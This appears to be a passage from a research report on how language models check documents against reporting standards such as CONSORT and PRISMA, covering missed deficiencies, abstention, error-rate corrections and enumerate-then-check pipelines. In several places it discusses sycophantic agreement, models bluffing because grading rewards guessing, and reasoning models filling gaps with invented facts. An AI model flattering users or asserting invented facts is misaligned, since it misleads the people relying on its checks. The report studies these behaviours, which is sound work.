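A checker with only two verdicts can't abstain. If it doesn't mark something as non-compliant, it marks it as compliant, which is also a claim about the document.

In the example of 100 requirements, the original checker passed 81 items, of which 18 were faulty. Those 18 errors can look like either too little assertion or over-confidence, depending on which verdicts one counts. The checker flagged only 12 of the 30 faults, so its negative verdicts suggest that it asserted too little. But only 63 of its 81 positive verdicts, or 78%, were right, so if it had stated 95% confidence in each of them, it would have been over-confident by 17 points.

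In these cases, therefore, models that appear cautious are making unsupported positive claims. On RCTBench, He and colleagues counted unlisted items as compliant, so GPT-4o could make such a claim by leaving an item off its list.

Adding a "cannot tell" label would separate the two readings. The table shows how the invented checker's results might change if it used the new label only for items it had previously passed.

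| | Faulty items: flagged / cannot tell / passed | Sound items: flagged / cannot tell / passed | Share of passed items that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 12 / – / 18 | 7 / – / 63 | 22% |
| Three labels, had been holding back | 12 / 14 / 4 | 7 / 10 / 53 | 7% |
| Three labels, over-confident | 12 / 1 / 17 | 7 / 1 / 62 | 22% |
| Three labels, unsure but unable to tell items apart | 12 / 6 / 12 | 7 / 21 / 42 | 22% |

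A checker that had detected most of the gaps would move them to the new label, and its remaining passes would become much more reliable. An over-confident checker would hardly use the label. The last row shows why counting abstentions is not enough. That checker abstains on a third of the items it used to pass, but its abstentions are unrelated to whether the items are faulty, so its remaining passes are no more reliable than before. This matters because, as Moon found, the wording of a prompt can raise a model's abstention rate without making its abstentions follow the stated threshold.

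The label should also be limited to cases where the checker can't decide whether the text is sufficient or whether the item applies. Otherwise a model could use it for every omission and appear never to make a negative claim.

Existing results are mixed. In the CTRAG system, GPT-4 often answered "no evidence" for non-compliant controls but seldom passed them, which looks more like holding back than over-confidence. In the test with edited pictures, the models chose "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see" for missing parts. Neither RCTBench nor the PRISMA study gave GPT-4o an option like "no evidence" or "hard to see", so its wrong passes there fit either description.

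### Four possible causes in training

If GPT-4o's misses come from its training, several features of that training could be responsible, and they would lead to different behaviour when a report omits a required item.

| Possible cause | Predicted verdict on an omission | Predicted use of a "cannot tell" label |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for unsupported statements | The verdict with a sentence to quote, usually "compliant" | Frequent |
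| Training on human approval | A plain verdict without hedging, perhaps a pleasing one | Rare |
| Grading that rewards guessing | Whichever verdict is likelier | Rare |
| Mostly compliant documents | "Compliant", unless authors usually fail the item | No clear prediction |

### Penalties for unsupported statements

This cause comes closest to what He and colleagues had in mind. Developers want models to invent less, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that several methods of post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) reduce inventions. If graders in such training penalised every claim they couldn't trace to a sentence in the source, they would accept "The report describes a computer-generated sequence" but might mark down "the report does not say who assigned the patients", even when it is true, because it can't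 be traced to any sentence. A model could learn from this to avoid claims of absence.

A small amount of training on one kind of document can have such side effects on another. *Represented but misread* reports an experiment in which OLMo 2 7B learned to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The model was fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles. Adding the judgements raised $d'$ on new articles from −0.30 to 4.28, but lowered it on short chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, which is worse than chance. It fell on chat because the signs that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat in the same way.

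If training penalized claims of absence in general, models should avoid such claims in many tasks, and they don't. Qwen3-Max flagged nearly every abstract that lacked a funding statement. In code review, models rejected correct programs for violating requirements that the models had invented. Fox and colleagues tested a method that lists the facts in a consultation and then checks the clinical note for each one. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes as missing something, mostly trivial facts that no real note contains.

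GPT-4o in particular seems fairly willing to point out that information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions without a proper answer. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average abstention rates on these questions in the main comparison. All the models did badly on some question sets, but GPT-4o's high ranking would be surprising if it were unusually reluctant to mention a gap.

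### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues examined whether over-confident language originates in this process. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without RLHF expressed doubt more often than certainty, and models with it did the reverse.

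They then tested an open reward model on answers about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with an expression of certainty scored 0.82, and statements with an expression of doubt scored −1.86. The human preferences used to train the reward model showed a much weaker version of this pattern. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so people mildly disliked hedging but did not favor certainty.

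This would explain why a model writes "compliant" rather than "probably compliant", but not why it prefers "compliant" to "non-compliant", since both are unhedged. If anything, RLHF of this kind should make definitive negative claims more common.

Training on human approval could still favour good news. People may prefer answers that agree with them, and a model that learns to agree with its users might also agree with whoever wrote a document. This would fit the agreeableness bias found in judges of programming feedback. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the parts of a model that carry an opinion stated in the prompt into the answer. The base model already had these parts before post-training. In the post-trained version, the ten strongest had more than twice the effect (0.116 against 0.051), while the parts that retrieve the answer had hardly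 changed.

The RCTBench prompt, however, contained no opinion to agree with. One could test whether approval is the cause by adding a sentence such as "I believe this report meets every item" to half of the prompts. If it is, GPT-4o should pass many more faulty items with that sentence, and flag more sound ones with a sentence expressing the opposite opinion.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confident falsehoods to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

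$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

while abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the answer is almost certainly wrong. Between two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will get the higher score. Developers who optimise for such tests may therefore end up with models that bluff like students in an exam.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but possibly less than for an answer with invented details. They argue that adding a few tests for invented answers won't help much as long as the main tests reward guessing.

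They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ reduces the left side to $p - t$, so a model should answer only when $p$ is above $t$. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points (the paper gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't match its formula). Multiplying the scores by $1-t$ and adding $t$ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining, which is the rule Moon tested.

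In a compliance check, both "compliant" and "non-compliant" can earn a point. If the probability of a fault is 40%, passing the item earns 0.6 on average, flagging it earns 0.4 and "cannot tell" earns nothing. At 60%, passing earns 0.4 and flagging earns 0.6. The argument therefore predicts that an unsure model will guess, choosing "non-compliant" whenever a fault seems more likely than not. It doesn't predict that the model will withhold a verdict or be biased against negative ones.

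On RCTBench, saying nothing about an item amounted to guessing "compliant". Training that rewards guessing may explain why a model doesn't volunteer that it is unsure. The lean towards "compliant" needs a further explanation, such as an expectation that most items are fine.

Other evidence fits the prediction about abstention but not the one about leniency. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason, which often rewards correct answers to mathematics and science problems, reduced abstention by 24% on average. Yet the top six models on RCTBench all reason before they answer. So on this benchmark, training that discourages "I don't know" is associated with finding more faults, perhaps because the extra reasoning outweighs the tendency to guess.

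### Mostly compliant documents

He and colleagues also observe that the models default to the most common label, "compliant". This can be sensible because only 15% of the RCTBench labels are "non-compliant", so the odds against a fault are about 5.6 to 1 before the checker reads anything. A checker that finds no relevant statement should flag the item only if that failure multiplies the odds of a fault by more than 5.6.

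This requires a search that finds at least 82% of existing statements, by the earlier formula for an empty search. If the search finds only half of them, an empty result raises the probability of a fault from 15% to about 26%, and a perfectly calibrated checker that treats both errors as equally bad should pass the item. A model that correctly accounts for its poor search would then look reluctant to report omissions, even though its probability estimates were right and its weakness was the search.

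If models based their judgments on actual failure rates, they would be strict on items that authors usually fail. Most reviews fail both the item on funding statements and the item on methods for displaying results. Qwen3-Max was strict about funding statements but passed every review on the display methods. Judges of medical answers were also lenient, even on a dataset where most answers were incomplete.

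This evidence counts only against the frequency of faults in the test as an explanation, and the models had no access to that frequency. A model's prior expectations come from its training data, where most discussions of published trials may treat the reports as adequate. Nobody has measured GPT-4o's prior expectations about a typical report.

Stating the failure rate in the prompt would be one way to find out. In the authorship experiments of *Represented but misread*, the prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%. An ideal judge would shift the log-odds of its answers by $\ln 16$, or 2.77, between the two. The base models shifted by 6–51% of that amount. After post-training, five of the six models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, though the size of the effect depended on the wording.

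Current assistants may therefore overreact to a stated failure rate. If GPT-4o misses failures because it expects reports to comply, telling it that 87% of reports fail item 10 should make it flag that item far more often. But it would probably also flag more reports that comply, because a failure rate doesn't show which reports fail.

### Before and after post-training

The most direct way to test whether training causes a behavior is to compare the same model before and after training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that outsiders can't do this for models available only through a company's interface. They can't obtain the base version, so they can't separate the effect of post-training from other differences between models. The study instead uses open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage.

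Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's comparison for GPT-4, a predecessor of GPT-4o. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Post-training can evidently change how a model's confidence relates to its accuracy, but the options in this test were the letters A to D, and none meant that something was missing.

*Represented but misread* contains the closest test of negative claims. It gave models true and false statements containing "not", such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and asked whether each was true. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, even though a simple classifier could read the right answer from their internal activity without error.

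| Model | $d'$ of the answers, base model | $d'$ after supervised fine-tuning | $d'$ of the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

For OLMo 2 and Apertus, post-training had the opposite effect from the one that He and colleagues suspect. The base models rejected true negative statements, and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, largely or entirely corrected this. OLMo 3 started out perfect and got slightly worse. However, judging a statement about where a city lies is very different from noticing that a report lacks a sentence.

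On the authorship task, post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average across six model families. So even if post-training did make GPT-4o worse at finding faults, it may have done so by making the model's answers less sensitive to the difference between sound and faulty items, rather than by making the model more cautious.

AbstentionBench comes closer to testing for omissions. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of its questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, so that a model had to recognise that it lacked the necessary facts. They also followed one Llama 3.1 model through the stages of a post-training recipe called Tülu 3. Post-training generally made the model better at abstaining, but not when the context lacked a necessary detail. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, reduced abstention.

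This is the best available sign that post-training may fail to teach models to report missing information, or may even discourage them from doing so. The reasoning models in the same study often gave a definite final answer after expressing uncertainty in their written reasoning. That looks like noticing a gap and not reporting it, but the models filled the gap with invented facts, so their answers were confident rather than cautious. The questions also came without a standard listing what the text should contain.

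No published study seems to have compared a model's judgements, before and after post-training, of whether a document omits something that a standard requires. The term "over-calibrated" assumes that post-training causes the reluctance to report omissions, and this is therefore untested. Some rival explanations involve no trained reluctance. Fu and colleagues, for example, suggest that the attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing.

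Researchers could test this on the open models by deleting required statements from trial reports, asking every released stage of Tülu 3 or OLMo for the probability that each item is missing, and calculating $d'$ and the criterion $c$ at each stage. If post-training makes models reluctant to say that something is missing, $c$ should rise while $d'$ stays about the same. If $d'$ is already near zero in the base model, post-training can't have suppressed the ability to detect missing items, because the base model didn't have it. Only OpenAI could run this comparison on GPT-4o.

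## What missed deficiencies cost, and checks that catch more of them

Whatever makes a checker lenient, its misses make documents look more complete than they are and lead people to skip items they should have read. The size of both effects depends on the checker's error rates and on how many items are deficient.

### What Qwen3-Max left behind in 120 reviews

On 120 rehabilitation reviews, Kataoka and colleagues found that Qwen3-Max recognised 95.1% of the adherent items and 49.3% of the deficient ones, and that 78.2% of its verdicts were right. These three figures determine the share of items that were deficient. Call that share $\pi$, the recall on non-compliant items $r$, and the false-alarm rate $f$, which is 100% − 95.1% = 4.9%. The accuracy $A$ is then

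$$A = \pi r + (1-\pi)(1-f)$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{(1-f)-A}{(1-f)-r} = \frac{0.951-0.782}{0.951-0.493} = 0.37$$

So about 37% of the items were deficient. The checker's own report would put the figure much lower, because the share of items it flags is

$$q = \pi r + (1-\pi) f = 0.37 \times 0.493 + 0.63 \times 0.049 = 0.21$$

The remaining 79% are cleared items, and the share of those that are deficient is

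$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{1-q} = \frac{0.37 \times 0.507}{0.79} = 0.24$$

All three results (37%, 21% and 24%) are derived from the published rates. An average review has 53 items, of which about 20 are deficient. Qwen3-Max flags 11 items and clears 42, and about 10 of those 42 are deficient. The published counts for individual items add up to 1,172 wrong passes, or 9.8 per review, which is consistent with this estimate.

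The 24% is not a fixed property of the checker. With the same two error rates, it would change with the quality of the documents (all figures derived):

| Items that are deficient | Items the checker flags | Cleared items that are deficient |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 3% |
| 15% | 12% | 9% |
| 37% | 21% | 24% |
| 60% | 32% | 44% |

The checker slightly overstates the number of deficiencies in very good documents and badly understates it in poor ones. A journal that used it to compare its best and worst authors would therefore underestimate the difference between them.

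### Correcting the count

With known error rates, the formula for $q$ also gives the true share, by the same correction as for Jain and colleagues' pass rates:

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f} = \frac{0.213-0.049}{0.493-0.049} = 0.37$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this form of the correction for the failure rate of a model judged by another model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it step by step and credits Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate, from an imperfect test, how common a condition is.

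Getting back to 37% here doesn't show that the correction works, because the error rates came from the same reviews. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that in practice the rates have to come from a separate set of documents that people have labelled, and that a small set gives a rough estimate. On ten rehabilitation reviews, Kataoka and colleagues measured a recall of 55.0% and a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. With those rates, a flag share of 21.3% implies that 34% of items are deficient. The 95% interval for recall runs from 48.5% to 61.2%, and that uncertainty alone gives estimates between 30% and 39%.

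The correction also magnifies errors, because it divides by $r - f$. For Qwen3-Max this difference is 0.44, so an error of one percentage point in the flag share becomes an error of 2.3 points in the estimate. The best of the eight judges of clinical notes flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones. Its difference is only 0.018, so a one-point error would become an error of more than 50 points, and no correction could make its count usable.

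Applying error rates measured on one set of texts to another is also risky. In a case study in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large judged two other models' answers to biology questions. The equivalent of $r - f$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models can reverse which of them appears better. An editor who measured a checker's error rates on rehabilitation reviews and then used them to rank cardiology journals would run the same risk.

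### Clearing the well-reported items first

He et al. don't think models can replace experts, but they propose using models as "rule-out" tools because of their high recall for compliant items. A model would first clear the items that are obviously well reported, and experts would then focus on the rest.

Experts can safely skip the items a model marks compliant only if the model misses few deficiencies. High recall for compliant items shows only that it raises few false alarms. If experts relied on Qwen3-Max, they would skip 79% of the items and never see half of the deficiencies. Under the cost rule for thresholds, skipping those items is worthwhile only if missing a deficiency is at most about 3.2 times as bad as an unnecessary check.

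The scores published by He and colleagues allow a rough test on trial reports. Gemini-2.5-Flash had an F1 of 0.887 on compliant items. If its recall on them was at least 90%, as it was for many of the models, then between 13% and 20% of the items it cleared were not compliant. If it had cleared every item without reading, that figure would have been 30%. In an average report, it would have cleared 27 to 32 of the 37 items, including three to seven that it shouldn't have labelled compliant. Some of those were "not applicable", and skipping them does no harm, but their number can't be determined from the published scores.

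Given these error rates, it would be better for experts to check the items that Qwen3-Max passed than the ones it flagged. About 85% of its flags were correct, so an editor could send those straight to the authors. This would save much less time, because the experts would still have to read 42 of the 53 items.

A better version of the screening proposal would clear only some checklist items. The next table applies the clearance calculation to individual items, using the counts that Kataoka and colleagues published for the 120 reviews.

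| PRISMA item | Deficient reviews | Deficient reviews flagged | Reviews cleared | Cleared reviews that are deficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing interests | 6 | 5 | 109 | 1 (1%) |
| Effect measures | 3 | 0 | 120 | 3 (3%) |
| Certainty of the evidence, in the results | 77 | 75 | 44 | 2 (5%) |
| Methods for tabulating or displaying results | 92 | 0 | 120 | 92 (77%) |
| Eligibility criteria, in the abstract | 117 | 46 | 74 | 71 (96%) |

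Qwen3-Max never found a deficiency in effect measures, but it is fairly safe to let the model clear that item because authors rarely get it wrong. The model found 46 abstracts with deficient eligibility criteria, but almost every abstract it cleared on this item was also deficient. A journal could let the model clear the first three items in the table and have people check the last two. The journal would need to confirm this choice on new reviews, because some of these counts are small.

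### Surveys that use a model to measure reporting quality

Researchers have also started to use models to measure how well a whole literature reports its methods, with the share of items flagged as the finding. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) assessed 21,041 trial articles published between 1966 and 2024, which took 886,788 judgements. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, received the whole article and one CONSORT item at a time. It wrote its reasoning, answered "met" or "not met", and then stated its confidence as low, medium or high.

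By this measure, articles reported 27% of items before 1990 and 57% after 2010. Only 16.1% of articles described how the researchers concealed the allocation, and 2.2% gave the protocol's location.

Srinivasan and colleagues first tested the method on 50 articles that experts had already annotated. GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 0.97, a recall of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.81. The error analysis suggests that these figures count a met item as positive. If so, the model caught about 93% of non-compliant items but wrongly flagged 23% of compliant ones, which makes it too strict, unlike Qwen3-Max.

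On the same test, GPT-4o's figures imply that it caught about 86% of the unmet items, with a false-alarm rate of 25%. On RCTBench, where it had to list the faults itself, it caught at most 18%. The two sets of labels differ. The 50 articles have labels on individual sentences, and Jiang and colleagues note that such item-level labels usually count an item as reported if the article contains any related content. An unmet item is then one that the article doesn't address at all. This makes the 86% figure stronger evidence against over-calibration, because He and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o was reluctant to report exactly this kind of missing content.

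For the survey, Srinivasan and colleagues kept only the model's high-confidence judgements. On the benchmark used to validate the model, such judgements were 92% accurate, and the published scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 7% and a recall on non-compliant items of about 87%. High-confidence judgements made up 91% of the survey but must have made up a smaller share of the benchmark, because 92% accuracy on 91% of the items would already exceed the model's overall accuracy of 81%.

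Correcting the 57% for the model's errors gives about 55% using the error rates for high-confidence answers, and about 71% using the rates for all answers. The improvement since 1990 remains after either correction, provided that the model has the same error rates on old articles as on new ones.

A second validation covered 70 articles from the survey itself. Four authors, one of them a clinician, rated 2,210 of the model's decisions and found 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% incorrect. They could see the model's answers, which may have made them more inclined to agree. On ten articles that two people rated, the kappa for their agreement was 0.64.

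The validation also found a problem with items 3b, 6b, 7b and 14b, which concern events that don't happen in every trial. The model answered "not met" when an article didn't mention such an event, and the human raters considered this wrong because the event might not have occurred. Srinivasan et al. dropped all four items. He et al. counted silence on three of them as non-compliance, so a verdict considered wrong in one study could be correct in the other.

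A newer survey has a different weakness, in that it may mistake well-justified sample sizes for unjustified ones. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a system that rates the quality of published studies and links each judgement to a passage of text. Across 4,347 papers, statistical power was among the most common problems it found. In a check against expert labels, however, the system matched the experts on sample size justification in 26 of 30 trial protocols but in only 17 of 30 papers reporting results. Vowels and Cummins point out that such papers mention the sample size calculation briefly, if at all. The system could overlook a brief mention. It also reads protocols where it can find them, which should reduce these mistakes.

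### Enumerate, then check

The surveys ask about one requirement at a time, which seems to make models much better at noticing that something is missing. Fox and colleagues developed the same idea into a full method for clinical notes, where no standard lists in advance what each note should contain. It works like this:

1. A model reads the transcript of the consultation and lists the medically important facts. It doesn't see the note, so the note can't influence the list. The average list has 39 facts.
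2. Another call to a model audits the list. It removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral according to a written rubric. About 38 facts remain.
3. For each fact, a model answers a closed question about whether the note contains it. It takes a second look at any fact that seems to be absent.
4. The system keeps every verdict instead of combining them into a score.
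5. A fixed rule turns the verdicts into a decision, flagging the note if any critical fact is absent.

For a trial report, the standard takes the place of the transcript. Item 10 of CONSORT would be split into three entries: who generated the random sequence, who enrolled the participants, and who assigned them to treatments. A model that has to answer the third separately can't use the imaginary drug trial's computer-generated list or sealed envelopes as a reason to pass the item.

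Keeping the verdicts separate caught more omissions than averaging them. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among 38 barely changes a note's share. Flagging notes whose share fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of those with an omission, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Applying the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

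The rule also depends on the grading. If it also flagged notes that lack a supporting fact, detection would rise to 59.0%, but it would then flag 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

### Two methods and their results

For the second method, Fox and colleagues reran the best prompt from the first automated search, this time letting the model reason within a budget of 12,000 tokens, enough to list the facts and check them. The prompt has the model score each note from 0 to 10. Complete notes nearly always scored 10, so they flagged every note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

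| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Critical omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight original judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | – |
| Pipeline with the rule about critical facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | 39.7% |
| Evolved prompt with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 58.9% |

Both methods are far better than the original judges, but neither comes close to solving the problem. If 30% of notes had an omission, 25% of the notes that the pipeline passed would still have one, as would 22% of those that the evolved prompt passed. A hospital therefore couldn't use either method to decide which notes nobody needs to read.

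The pipeline's flags are more useful than the evolved prompt's. At that rate of omissions, about 80% of the pipeline's flags would be correct, compared with 72% of the evolved prompt's. The pipeline names the missing fact, grades it and quotes the transcript, so a doctor can check it in seconds, whereas the evolved prompt returns only a number. In 2026 prices, the pipeline costs $0.45 per note and the evolved prompt $0.046. The pipeline is cheap compared with a doctor's time, though perhaps not for a product that writes thousands of notes a day.

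Fox and colleagues chose both flag rules after seeing some of the results. The pipeline's rule still held up on the 162 omissions that hadn't influenced it, catching 27.8% of them. Its grading of facts as "critical" is less certain. A physician who graded ten of the flagged facts without seeing the system's grades called only one critical at first, and six after reviewing them again with the context. The physician thought all ten were medically important.

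Both rules did much worse on real notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the notes that a panel of models had cleared. The evolved prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. These false-alarm rates are probably too high, because real notes leave out more than one fact and the panel may have missed some omissions. With a new threshold, the evolved prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best original judge caught 29.9% at a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, so the evolved prompt's remaining advantage on real notes is mainly fewer false alarms. The pipeline's flags were still informative, since it named the fact that the panel had found missing in 34 of the 45 notes it rightly flagged.

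### The list, the closed questions and the reasoning

Enumerate-then-check changes several things at once, so Fox and colleagues ran control experiments to find out which matter. They compared the methods by paired discrimination, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

| What the judge did | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| Gave one score for the whole note | 0.570 |
| The same, with the list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
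| The same, with room to reason but no list | 0.670 |
| The same, with both the list and room to reason | 0.699 |
| Answered a closed question about each fact, without reasoning | 0.786 |

The list accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786, and the closed questions account for the rest. Even with the list, the judge that gave a single score used only four different values for 198 notes. Splitting the judgement into abstract criteria didn't help. A judge that scored several named qualities of each note, using an open question for each quality, reached only 0.568 on the full set of notes.

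Reasoning closed almost half of the gap, but no combination of list and reasoning matched the closed questions. The evolved prompt, however, worked only with reasoning. Without it, the prompt caught 10.3% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 9.6%, which is no better than guessing. With reasoning, the plain prompt discriminated as well as the evolved one (0.670 against 0.669), but Fox and colleagues didn't test whether it would also give complete notes a perfect score, which would allow a similar flag rule.

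These results are much more consistent with models failing to notice deficiencies than with models being reluctant to report them. A closed question tells the model where to look without making a negative answer any more welcome.

The pipeline's gain comes with a weakness in detecting false statements. Its score counts missing facts, and a misstated or invented fact in the note hardly changes that count. Its paired discrimination on false statements was only 0.661, compared with 0.939 for the best original judge, so anyone who uses the pipeline also needs a separate check for false statements. The evolved prompt doesn't have this weakness and scored 0.978.

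### Is the test circular?

The pipeline lists facts from the transcript and looks for them in the note. Fox and colleagues built their benchmark in almost the same way, and the same model extracted the facts in both cases. The pipeline might therefore score well because its method resembles the one that produced the answer key.

A cruder recipe with different prompts, which used the judge model to extract the facts, reached 0.801 on the same notes, so the result doesn't depend on one model or one set of prompts. A physician also reviewed ten of the notes on which the pipeline and the best original judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which answer, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. In six of them, the pipeline had named the exact fact that the researchers removed.

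The recipe is good evidence against the narrow objection that the pipeline benefits from sharing a model with the answer key. It doesn't address the broader objection, because the recipe also lists facts from the transcript, and the benchmark defines an omission as a fact from the transcript that the note lacks. The physician's verdicts do address the broader objection, but there are only ten, and the physician is one of the authors.

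The broader objection is weaker for compliance checking. Experts may disagree about which facts a clinical note should include, but CONSORT or a bank's lending rules state what a document must contain. A list taken from the standard resembles the answer key because the standard defines the right answer.

### Facts that the note states twice

Both methods fail on the 57 notes that have lost one statement of a fact but still contain that fact elsewhere. The pipeline's rule flagged none of them, and the evolved prompt flagged four, or 7%, which is close to its false-alarm rate.

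Such notes arguably aren't deficient, but Fox and colleagues point out that in 55 of the 61 cases they built, the surviving statement was under a different heading. Someone who consults the allergy list can easily miss an allergy that appears only in the doctor's closing thoughts. They suggest checking each section of the note separately.

In compliance checking, the right verdict depends on the wording of the rule. Most CONSORT items can be satisfied anywhere in the report, so a checker that finds the statement in an unexpected place should pass the item. PRISMA, however, has 12 items that apply to the abstract. A review that names its funder only on the last page fails the abstract's funding item, and a checker that searches the whole document would wrongly pass it.

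### A list of questions for trial reports

For clinical trials, the 119 questions in SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM, a June 2026 dataset by Jiang and colleagues, can serve as the list. They derived the questions from 83 checklist items. Human experts answered the questions for 100 trial protocols and the 100 articles reporting the same trials' results.

The questions separate things that a single item combines. One SPIRIT item covers both care after the trial and compensation for people it harms. With one label per item, a protocol that mentions only the care might count as complete or as deficient, and the label wouldn't show what to add. Another 26 questions appear only if an earlier answer makes them relevant. For example, the question about why a trial stopped early appears only if the article reports that it did. This avoids some of the confusion between "not reported" and "not applicable".

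In the automated version, which works much like the pipeline for clinical notes, a smaller model picks out sentences and GPT-5 answers from them. If the search finds nothing, the system automatically fills in an answer such as "not reported", treating the empty search as an omission. Across the 119 questions, GPT-5 had a mean sensitivity of 0.824 and a mean specificity of 0.889. When experts chose the sentences, mean sensitivity rose to 0.894 and mean specificity to 0.935. Answering all the questions costs about $1.45 per article.

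These averages cover very different kinds of questions, so they don't translate directly into recall on non-compliant items. In addition, about 49% of the answers in the dataset were defaults rather than an annotator's decision on that question, either because earlier annotators had marked no relevant sentence or because the question didn't apply. If the earlier annotators overlooked a relevant sentence, the dataset wrongly records an omission.

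The system has no rule yet for when to raise a flag. Jiang and colleagues plan to work on combining the answers into a summary, and the clinical notes suggest that they should avoid a simple percentage. An editor would first have to decide which of the 119 elements are critical, just as the rubric marks which medical facts are critical. Failing to state who assigned the patients probably matters more than failing to attach the consent form.

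### What to measure before relying on a checker

An editor or buyer should ask for the checker's recall on non-compliant items and its false-alarm rate, both measured at the setting it will use. The next table applies the PRISMA results of three models to documents in which 37% of items are deficient. The last four columns are derived.

| Model | Recall on non-compliant items | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Items flagged | Flags that are correct | Cleared items that are deficient |
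|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9% | 2.7% | 74% | 14% | 88% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.3% | 4.9% | 78% | 21% | 85% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 22.8% | 80% | 46% | 69% | 10% |

The accuracies differ by only six points, but an item that GPT-4o clears is almost three times as likely to be deficient as one that GPT-5 clears. GPT-5 would suit an editor who wants to skip some reading, while GPT-4o would suit one who plans to read everything and wants a short list of probable faults to send to authors.

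A single summary score can mislead even more. GPT-4o's mean F1 did so in the earlier test by Jiang and colleagues, where the score for always giving the most common answer was not much lower. In the newer dataset, 198 of 200 articles don't include the consent form as an appendix, so a checker that always answers "no" to that question would be right 99% of the time.

Measuring recall also requires enough known faults. If a checker catches 50 of 100, its true recall could plausibly be from 40% to 60%. If it catches 10 of 20, the range is about 30% to 70%. At the fault rates in RCTBench, getting 100 faults means labelling about 18 trial reports. More would be better, because faults in the same report tend to have something in common. The people labelling the reports shouldn't see the model's answers first.

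People usually review only the items a checker flags, so they never find out what it missed. They can estimate the misses by also reading a random sample of the items it cleared. Suppose Qwen3-Max checks 1,000 items and flags 213, of which 182 are real deficiencies. An editor then reads 100 of the 787 cleared items, picked at random, and finds that 24 are deficient. That implies about 189 misses in all, a recall of 182 / (182 + 189), or 49%, and a false-alarm rate of about 5%. With a sample of 100, the recall could be anywhere between 41% and 58%, but even 58% is low enough that someone still needs to read the cleared items.
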